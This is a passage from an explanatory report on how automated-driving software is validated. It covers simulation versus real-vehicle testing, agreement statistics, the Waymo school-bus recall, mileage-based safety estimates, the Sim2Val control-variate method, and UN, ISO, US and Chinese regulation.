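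They also traced the car's late stops to openpilot's vision network overestimating the distance to the vehicle ahead. The car tended to come closer to hitting that vehicle when the overestimate was larger, with a correlation of −0.89 over the 45 runs. An open-loop test also predicted the bench results. The researchers moved the virtual car along a recorded path, fed the pictures to the network and measured only the distance error. Averaged over each combination, this error had a correlation of −0.90 with how close the bench car came to a collision.

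The open-loop test needs no car and can run faster than real time, so the researchers could try 333 positions of the sun. Low sun straight ahead made the network underestimate the distance, so the car stopped earlier. Sun from the right rear cast the shadows of roadside pillars across the scene and made the network overestimate the distance. However, both the open-loop test and the bench used CARLA's pictures. Their agreement shows only that the cheaper open-loop test can stand in for the bench within the same virtual world, and a network could react differently to real shadows.

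### Autoware and 40 milliseconds

Beck and colleagues could only compare the delays their two setups happened to have, but Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) added delay on purpose in *MMRHP*. Their platform used a 1:28 model car in an arena 4.2 metres square. It tested Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system, which received all its sensor data from a CARLA town. The paper calls the platform HIL, but by the definitions used here it is a small VIL setup.

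The researchers had Autoware follow a fixed route while delaying its commands by 0, 10, 20, 40, 60 or 80 milliseconds. With delays of up to 20 milliseconds, the car stayed about half a metre from the route on average. At 40 milliseconds the error jumped to 19.35 metres because the car missed a turn. The arena is much smaller than that, so the figure is presumably in virtual-town metres. The size of the error after a missed turn depends mostly on how long the car keeps going, so the useful result is that it failed at delays of 40 milliseconds and above.

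The total delay at the point of failure was about 100 milliseconds. Besides the added 40 milliseconds, updating the virtual world and its sensors took 37 on average, sending a command to the car took 9, and Autoware took 15. The paper gives the limit as about 49 milliseconds, which appears to count only the added delay and the command link.

The exact limit is also uncertain because the time for updating the virtual world varied with a standard deviation of 23 milliseconds, more than the difference between the 20- and 40-millisecond tests. Some cycles in the 20-millisecond test must therefore have been slower than many in the 40-millisecond test. The measurements show that CARLA was the main source of this variation. For this car and this route, the data support only an approximate total limit of 80 to 100 milliseconds.

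The model car responded slowly, which left little margin for added delay. After a steering command, it needed 0.85 seconds to reach 90 percent of its final response. A car at 50 km/h in the virtual town covers 12 metres in that time. The model car also changed its speed by about twice the commanded amount. The researchers explain how to correct this but not whether they did so before the Autoware tests. If they did not, the car was driving faster than Autoware intended, and under the lane-keeping rule given earlier, doubling the speed halves the delay that the steering can tolerate. The sharp fall shows that a loop can seem to work well until shortly before it fails, but it is not evidence for a 100-millisecond limit in full-size cars.

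The model's position system had an error of about 10 millimetres, which is small for inexpensive equipment. Multiplied by 28, that becomes 29 centimetres in the virtual town. In a separate run without added delay, Autoware's average distance from the route was 25 centimetres, so the measurement was too coarse to show how much of that distance Autoware caused.

### Real sensors in front of a simulated scene

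A laboratory can also use real sensors without a moving car. Reway drove test scenarios on a proving ground in daylight, at night and in rain, then recreated them in front of a camera and a radar. Some scenarios followed the pattern of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. In the laboratory, Reway used both methods described for HIL rigs, stimulating the real sensors and injecting data downstream of them.

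Reway's measure, G, compares how well the perception system does on the proving ground and in the laboratory. In most scenarios the system did worse in the laboratory, so the simulation was pessimistic. Stimulating the real sensors consistently gave results closer to those from the proving ground than injection did, so injection is convenient on a rig with many cameras but less accurate. Reway concludes that daytime tests could move to the laboratory, while tests in bad weather still need real drives until the models of rain and similar disturbances improve. Other researchers can check such comparisons against the open *TWICE Dataset* (Novicki Neto, Reway and colleagues, 2023), which contains recordings of the same scenarios from a test track and from the laboratory, including rain, night and snow.

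A pessimistic bias does not guarantee that a simulator errs on the safe side, because the bias is an average over scenarios and G measures perception, not driving. The small-car study shows that the direction of the error depends on the software. A network trained only on real pictures did worse in simulation than in reality because the synthetic pictures confused it. A program that groups points into obstacles did better in simulation because the depth data was clean. A maker therefore cannot measure a simulator's bias once and apply it to the next version of the driving software if that version's perception works differently.

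### What counts as agreement

*Empirical Simulation Validation*, a 2023 presentation from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), compares an automated car's left turn on a proving ground with the same turn in simulation. The sensor detections differed, but the car's path was nearly the same, and in both cases it decided to turn before the other vehicle arrived. An engineer could therefore accept this simulator for testing the planning software but not for testing object detection.

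Paths are the easiest thing to compare. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco used the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and neither turns back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. On the hard course, the end-to-end network's path in SIL was 3.25 metres from the real one by this measure, and its path in mixed reality was 0.30 metres from it.

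Similar paths can still lead to different outcomes, since a few centimetres can separate a near miss from a collision. Outcomes can also match when the paths are further apart. The modular system failed four times in eight in both mixed reality and reality, although its paths differed by 0.84 metres. The study doesn't report the distance between two real runs of the same test, which would show how much of each gap is ordinary variation.

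Comparing passes and failures is closer to the purpose of a test, but the overall agreement rate can mislead. The table shows invented results for 1,000 scenarios, each run once in a simulator and once on a track. It assumes that repeating any run would give the same result.

| | Failed on the track | Passed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in the simulator | 10 | 40 |
| Passed in the simulator | 40 | 910 |

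The failure rate is 5 percent both in the simulator and on the track, and the verdicts agree in 92 percent of the scenarios. But the simulator detected only 10 of the 50 scenarios in which the real car failed, and the other 40 would have counted as safe. A simulator that passed every scenario would agree with the track 95 percent of the time without detecting any of the failures.

Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for agreement by chance:

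*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two setups that each fail 5 percent of scenarios at random would agree on 90.5 percent of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Here *κ* is (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16. A *κ* of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For safety, the clearest figure is still the share of real failures that the simulator found, which is 20 percent in this case.

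The same problem occurred in the small-car study. Over the three courses and both systems, the real car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the simulated car in 5 of 29. These totals are fairly close, but no combination of system and course failed in both reality and SIL. The real failures came from the modular system on the hard course and the end-to-end network in the new room, while the simulated failures all came from the end-to-end network on the hard course.

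Single runs in the two setups can disagree by chance. The modular system failed about half of its real runs on the hard course. Even a perfect simulator with the same failure rate would match the pass-or-fail result of a single real run only about 50 percent of the time (0.5² + 0.5²). In borderline scenarios, engineers therefore have to repeat the test in both setups and compare failure rates.

A developer who only wants to choose between two versions of the software can use a simulator that reports far too many failures, as long as it reports more for the worse version. But the ranking can also be wrong. On the hard course, the end-to-end network drove better in reality, with no failures, while the modular system failed four times in eight. In SIL, the network failed every time and the modular system never did. Stocco (2026) concludes in the lecture slides *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous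 Driving Systems* that one simulator can lead to opposite results for different designs. In the earlier examples, rankings stayed the same between NuRec and other image generators, but those comparisons were between versions of similar software, which is an easier test, and checked one simulator against another rather than against a real vehicle.

### How researchers measure the gap

Published studies seldom compare test verdicts. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) classified 235 peer-reviewed studies that measure or try to reduce the reality gap. Of these, 107 compare sensor data or perception results, and 96 compare the car's behaviour or path. Only 34 report safety outcomes, including 26 with collision rates and 8 with rates of passed tests or driver takeovers. The review covers academic publications from 2018 onwards,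 so it would miss comparisons that companies keep private or publish only as reports.

Sixteen of the studies contain no real evaluation, and fifteen of those propose a way to reduce the gap without testing whether it does. Seven of the 235 examine the car's estimate of its own position, but none treats it as the main aspect of the gap. Evidence on this point is weak, because the small-car study did not test it either and instead supplied positions from motion capture.

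Image comparisons alone do not show whether the software will drive similarly. Stocco reports experiments with networks that make simulated images look more real. Image-similarity scores had a weak or negligible correlation with how the driving software behaved, and several correlations had the opposite sign from the one expected. The only measure with a moderate correlation for lane keeping and vehicle detection compared just the part of the image relevant to the task. A different sky colour lowers a general score without necessarily affecting the steering, and a slightly misplaced lane line may hardly change the score.

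Researchers have paired simulated and real-vehicle tests in two orders. In early work from 2020, Fremont and colleagues specified scenarios in a simulator and then repeated matching ones with a real car. Starting in simulation lets engineers pick the cases that look dangerous, but on the track a dummy or a second car never moves exactly as its simulated counterpart did. Fei and colleagues describe an earlier method in which engineers first record an automated speed-control function on the proving ground with precise instruments, then rebuild the measured conditions in simulation. The inputs then match closely, so any difference in the outcome is easier to trace. However, the comparison covers only situations that were safe enough to stage.

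### From small cars to full-size ones

Most of the detailed evidence on VIL and mixed reality comes from small cars, which differ from full-size cars most in the effect of delay. The car in the four-setup study moved at about 0.6 m/s in its motion tests, so it would travel 6 centimetres during a delay of 100 milliseconds, while a car at 20 m/s would travel 2 metres. The researchers acknowledge that the small car's tyres, suspension and weight also behave differently from those of a full-size car. They expect similar problems in full-size cars, but of a different magnitude.

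The causes identified, unfamiliar-looking images and overly clean depth data, should apply more widely than the failure rates and the ranking of the two systems, which come from one car on three indoor courses.

One of their conclusions may depend on the size of the car. They found that errors in perception contributed more to failures than errors in the car's motion, and that replacing the simulated car with the real one changed little as long as the pictures stayed synthetic. Beck and colleagues made the same replacement with a full-size car and got many collisions that SIL had missed. Both of their setups used pictures from CARLA, so the difference came from how the car responded. The brakes matter far more when stopping from 48 km/h than when weaving around boxes at walking pace or slower.

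The setups can be compared using a full-size vehicle. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues count 76 studies that used a full-size vehicle and 9 that used small vehicles or robots. Only one study examines whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a large one. Stocco's slides describe tests with a Volkswagen Passat that has five cameras and three lidars, in which researchers deliberately disturb the input to the driving software and record failures such as oversteering and leaving the road. Repeating those disturbances in SIL, VIL and mixed reality would show whether perception still accounts for most failures at normal road speeds.

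## What road driving adds and how the evidence is combined

A track test or a simulated street contains only what engineers have put into it. On public roads, unplanned situations arise at their natural frequency, among people who aren't part of the test. Road driving can therefore reveal faults that earlier testing missed, as it did in 2025 with the driverless taxis of the US company Waymo.

### Passing a stopped school bus

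In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and wait until it has finished. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 3,067 affected vehicles and traces the error to a software feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. While the car waited, the software could classify it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to clear the path.

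Waymo's cars began to pass buses only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. A separate test of the new predictions might well have shown an improvement, because the harm came from their effect on an existing feature that Waymo had not changed.

Waymo rolled the release out broadly in mid-September. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus and then passed it before the stop arm had retracted. Nobody issued a citation, and Waymo found the event through its fleet monitoring. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Corrected software reached all the cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knows of 12 citations and no collisions.

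The recall report does not describe the tests Waymo ran before the August release, so it is unclear whether a simulator would have produced the fault. The report does show that those tests did not stop the release and that road data led engineers to the cause. To expose the fault, a simulated test would have needed a bus that stayed stopped long enough for the software to determine that the car was in the way. A scenario that ended once the car had stopped correctly would have counted as a pass.

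The Robot Report describes a letter in which Austin's school district counted five incidents after Waymo had assured it that new software would solve the problem. Another followed on 12 January 2026, after the recall. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account of it.

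An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the sequence includes a step that a closed-loop test can easily leave out. If the simulator correctly answers every question the car sends, the car passes this test every time. Simulated traffic that always obeys the law would also leave out the five other vehicles.

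### People, weather and wear

Simulated road users follow a formula or copy recorded drivers, most of whom were reacting to a car with a person at the wheel. A pedestrian who looks for eye contact will not find it in a driverless car, and a driver who expects the car to yield may push in front of it. Local people may also change their behaviour over months as they learn how the car drives, and recordings made before its launch cannot show this. Engineers can simulate these reactions, but they first have to observe them around the real car.

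Sensors also change with use. Mud covers lenses, stones chip them and mountings loosen, while a rig simulates a clean lens and a camera that points exactly where the software assumes. Yu and colleagues measured how a misaligned camera shifts the apparent positions of objects, but only data from a fleet in service can show how many of its cars have a misaligned camera after three winters.

Reway's comparison left bad-weather tests to real drives, but on a proving ground engineers choose the rain conditions. Road driving adds combinations that nobody would think to test, such as low sun on a wet road seen through a scratched lens.

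### How often a situation occurs

Even a perfect simulator would leave a gap in the evidence. It can show how often the car fails in a given situation, but not how often the car will meet that situation. The failure rate on the road depends on both:

failures per mile = sum over all situations of (encounters per mile × share of encounters that end in failure)

Suppose the car mishandles one in 500 cut-ins in simulation. If another driver cuts in every 10 miles on the road, the car fails once every 5,000 miles. If that happens every 1,000 miles, the car fails once every 500,000 miles. The failure rate on the road differs by a factor of 100 even though the simulated result is the same. Engineers add up the failure rates for the situations on their list, so the total leaves out failures in any situation they didn't list.

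Testers can measure most encounter rates with human-driven cars, and these rates remain useful when the software changes. But the driving software also affects what the car encounters. A car that leaves large gaps gets more cut-ins, and one that brakes hesitantly may have more vehicles close behind it.

### Counting miles without a death

The most direct evidence of safety would be a large number of miles without a serious crash. If such events occur independently at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

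e^(−*r* × *n*)

The chance of driving *n* clean miles is about 5 percent when the true rate *r* is 3/*n*, and smaller when the rate is higher. After *n* clean miles, engineers therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

In the US, according to NHTSA (2026), 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. To show that a self-driving car's rate is lower, developers would need

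*n* = 3 / (1.10 / 100,000,000) ≈ 273 million miles

or 439 million kilometres, without a single death. The target also moves. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99, which would raise the distance to 303 million miles.

A car that is safer than average could easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the average has a 5 percent chance of covering 273 million miles without a death. The chance is 22 percent for a car twice as safe and 74 percent for one ten times as safe. If one death occurs, developers need about 431 million miles in total to support the same conclusion.

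The national average is also a rough comparison, because it covers motorways, country roads, motorcycles and drunk drivers, whereas a driverless taxi may operate in only a few cities. One crash can kill several people, so the assumption that events are independent fits counts of fatal crashes better than counts of deaths.

A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, covers 300,000 miles a day and would need about two and a half years to reach 273 million miles. An event that occurs once in a million miles is much easier to study, because the fleet could show that it has become rarer by driving 3 million miles without one, which would take ten days. Developers therefore also count frequent events, such as minor crashes and hard braking. These counts are weaker evidence about deaths, because a change that prevents many minor crashes may not prevent any fatal ones.

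### Why each software release weakens the count

The calculation assumes that the car stays the same, but developers change the software while the miles add up. Waymo's release of 20 August came 77 days before the correction began on 5 November. In that time, the fleet in the example would cover about 23 million miles. If no one died, the upper limit on the release's death rate would be 13 per 100 million miles, about 12 times the US average.

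Developers can add up the miles driven by several releases, but this assumes that the newest is at least as safe as the earlier ones. The school bus fault shows how this assumption can fail. Before August, Waymo's cars had driven with the older feature without this behaviour, but those miles were misleading evidence about the same feature combined with new predictions. Old miles are stronger evidence when a release changes only the passenger screen than when it changes how the software predicts traffic, but nobody has a formula for how much stronger.

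A short road trial of each release would not solve the problem either. The 12 citations fell within 51 days, in which the example fleet would drive about 15 million miles, which implies roughly one citation per 1.3 million miles. At that rate, a trial of 100,000 miles would have had a 92 percent chance of producing no citations. Even if only one event in five led to a citation, the trial would have missed the fault about two times in three.

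### Correcting simulated drives with real ones

If engineers can't drive enough miles, they can try to learn more from each one. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, describe a method that uses simulated drives to sharpen an estimate from real ones. They start with *n* pairs, each consisting of a real drive and a simulation of the same scene with the same driving software. They then add *k* scenes that they have only simulated. Let *F* be a measurement from the real drive, such as the closest distance to another vehicle, and *G* the same measurement from the simulator. The estimate of the real average is

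average *F* − *β* × (average *G* in the pairs − average *G* in the simulation-only scenes)

Statisticians call *G* a control variate. The weight *β* determines how strongly the simulated results correct the real ones.

For example, the closest distance in 100 real drives averages 10.0 metres. In the simulations of those drives it averages 10.6 metres, and in 1,000 other simulated scenes 9.8 metres. The 100 scenes were therefore easier than usual in the simulator, and probably on the road too. With *β* = 0.9, the corrected estimate is

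10.0 − 0.9 × (10.6 − 9.8) = 9.28 metres

A constant error in the simulator cancels out. If it makes every distance half a metre too long, both simulated averages rise by the same amount and the estimate stays at 9.28. The simulator can be wrong as long as drives with small real distances also have small simulated ones. The correlation *ρ* measures how closely *F* and *G* follow this pattern. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if their values lie exactly on a rising straight line.

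The best weight is

*β* = *k* / (*k* + *n*) × covariance of *F* and *G* / variance of *G*

and with it the variance of the estimate, the square of its typical error, is

variance of *F* / *n* × (1 − *k* / (*k* + *n*) × *ρ*²)

Without simulation, the formula would reduce to its first part, the variance of *F* divided by *n*. The table applies the formula to 100 paired drives and 1,000 simulation-only scenes.

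| Correlation between simulated and real result | Reduction in variance | Real drives needed for the same precision without simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.4% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 129 |
| 0.8 | 58% | 239 |
| 0.9 | 74% | 379 |
| 0.99 | 89% | 917 |

A simulator of middling quality saves little, because the correlation enters the formula squared.

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tested the method on real drives through intersections and curves. They rebuilt the drives in a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets. For intersections, combining 138 real drives with their simulated versions and 781 further simulated scenes reduced the variance of the average closest distance by 82.9 percent. Without simulation, the same precision would have taken 807 real drives. The estimate moved from 10.6 to 9.6, and its standard error fell from 1.0 to 0.4. With 781 extra scenes,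 even a perfect simulator could have reduced the variance by only 85 percent, so more simulated scenes would have helped more than a better simulator.

The correlation in this test was above 0.9, probably in part because each simulation started from a recording of the real drive. If a lorry stood 3 metres from the car's path in reality, it stood there in the simulator too. Measurements that depend on how other drivers respond would be harder to match.

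In another experiment, Luo and colleagues used open-loop results from the nuPlan benchmark to help estimate closed-loop ones. For the average distance between planned and recorded paths near long vehicles, the correlation was 0.79, and 350 closed-loop runs combined with the open-loop results gave as precise an estimate as 715 closed-loop runs alone. The correlation was only about 0.43 for the share of intersection drives in which the car came within one second of a collision, so the open-loop results saved fewer runs for this measure, which is more relevant to safety.

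Their third test used a four-legged robot, whose simulated and real errors had a correlation of just 0.07, and the method reduced the variance by 0.3 percent. The researchers then used 50 of their 200 real tests to train a small network that predicts the real error from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, and they calculate that 145 tests are now equivalent to 200. But the 50 training tests also have to be run on the real robot, so the total is 195, and the variance fell by only about 6 percent.

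The method estimates averages, which Luo and colleagues call a limitation because rare disasters matter most for safety. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 scenarios, where the simulator missed most of the real failures, the simulator and track results have a correlation of 0.16, so even unlimited simulation would reduce the variance by at most 2.5 percent. The method is no help with deaths unless someone has died in a test drive, because *F* is otherwise zero in every pair.

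The estimate also requires that the real and simulated scenes come from the same mix of driving. Engineers tend to collect interesting scenes, and an average over those does not represent ordinary driving. Luo and colleagues point out that logs from an earlier version of the software can serve as *G* in place of a simulator. Old miles then help evaluate a new release by a measurable amount, which depends on how closely the two versions' results correlate. The developer still needs some real drives with the new version.

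### The UN rules

Regulators now expect developers to combine these kinds of evidence. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The two regulations, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, have similar content but belong to different treaties.

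Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose member countries recognise each other's approvals of vehicle types. The United Nations (2026) sent it to those countries on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members are each expected to begin their own procedure for writing the text into national law.

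In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that both texts rely less on strict test methods with pass marks than on three other elements, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The maker has to run a safety management system, monitor and report on its cars in service, and present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Simulation, track tests and road driving all have to contribute to that evidence. An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case and checks whether the maker's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech.

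A June 2026 amendment to the global technical regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires makers to document each simulation toolchain's scope and limitations. London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, citing the draft text, adds that makers must estimate numerical errors and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. The draft set no minimum realism and called for quality in proportion to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators and gains from strict documentation requirements, but a standard this open fits the co-chair's description.

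Under such a rule, a maker that uses a HIL rig would reasonably have to state how old the rig's camera images are compared with a real camera's, how often the simulator misses a deadline, and which parts of the sensor the injected data bypasses. For a SIL test in lockstep, the main limitation would be that the simulated clock stops while the software computes.

Assessors can also run their own tests to confirm the maker's results. In April 2026, the engineering association SAE proposed clarifying that this confirmatory testing would check the accuracy of the maker's tests, except for real-world tests that nobody can repeat precisely, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An assessor can rerun a simulation or a track manoeuvre, but has to judge a road drive, the most realistic evidence, largely from the maker's records. Guidance on how to apply both regulations, including a part on test environments,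 went to the UN forum in November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

### Qualifying a simulator

Neither UN text prescribes how to prove that a simulator is credible. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) now offers one method in ISO/PAS 34506, published on 7 October 2026 (ISO, 2026). ISO can publish a PAS (publicly available specification) faster than a full standard.

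Under the scheme, assessors examine how well a virtual test environment performs, how its makers developed it and how engineers use it, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. The last matters because an accurate simulator can still give worthless results for manoeuvres that its models do not cover. Makers can submit the results to support an approval under Regulation No. 185, but they still have to meet the regulation's own requirements.

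Before publication, ISO gave model- and software-in-the-loop testing as examples of what the document covers and said it might extend to HIL and VIL. The document does not assess the driving system itself or individual models, such as those of a sensor or the car's motion. Qualification therefore does not certify that a simulated camera resembles the real one, although unfamiliar-looking images caused many of the mismatches between simulation and reality in the tests with small cars. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British developer of driving software that contributed to the document, hopes it will develop further "to cover the latest advances in simulation methods".

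### The United States and China

The US federal government does not approve driving software before a car goes on sale. Instead, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards. *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities* (Balk, 2026) lists the federal tasks as standards, exemptions from them, vehicle defects and research, while the states have their own laws. Under an NHTSA order, companies have five days to report automated-vehicle crashes that meet certain criteria, and must report the others monthly.

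Federal scrutiny of the software therefore depends heavily on what happens on the road. In the school bus case, for example, the regulator opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2025, and a recall followed in December. The new UN text could change this, because the US belongs to the 1998 agreement. NHTSA asked for comments on the draft, including possible conflicts with existing US standards, in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A country that finds it cannot adopt such a regulation has to notify the UN forum and give its reasons.

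China has chosen a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it was published on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers Level 3 systems, which hand control back to a human when they reach their limits, and Level 4 systems, which need no human driver within set conditions. China's representative told the UN working group that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

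Chinese researchers have also presented a method for testing whether automated cars obey traffic rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it has 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria, and combines simulation, closed sites and real roads. A long list of criteria makes it easier to compare cars from different makers, but nobody can write a criterion for a situation they have not thought of.

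### How far simulation can replace road miles

The main argument for replacing road miles with simulation is that simulation can cover more varied situations. One well-chosen scenario with a school bus could be more useful than a million miles of ordinary traffic. Andreas Richter of Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles told Autonomous Vehicle International that thousands of test kilometres on the same roads represent only a small set of variations. *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) also rejects hours and kilometres as measures of simulation. Its scenario generator steers simulated traffic into risky states that random driving would hardly ever reach.

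However, somebody has to choose that scenario, and the simulator has to respond correctly in it. The 2023 experiments found flaws in the simulator as well as in the driving programs. A search for failures is especially likely to run into simulator flaws because it pushes the simulator towards conditions that its builders never checked. Even Siemens, which sells simulation software, describes models as only a coarse representation of reality and says their suitability for replacing real tests needs careful assessment.

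For tests that follow a fixed plan, Euro NCAP (2025) lets a maker use simulation to predict results for a grid of test cases, once the maker has shown that the simulation matches the maker's own physical tests. Euro NCAP then picks some of the cases at random and runs them with a real car. If a tenth of the predictions are wrong, ten random checks have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one error, and twenty checks have an 88 percent chance. This lets a maker replace most of its track tests while keeping a real chance that a poor simulation will be discovered.

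No such sample exists for situations outside the grid. Road miles remain necessary for these, but many of them will be driven after the release, with passengers on board. A gradual release limits the harm. If the whole example fleet ran a release with a fault that led to one citation per 1.3 million miles, it would receive one about every four days, or 13 over the 56 days between Waymo's first known event and the end of its correction. With the release on only a tenth of the cars, the fleet would receive one or two in that time, but the first would take about six weeks to appear. At that scale, the first citation from a fault ten times rarer would take more than a year, and newer software would probably have replaced the release by then.
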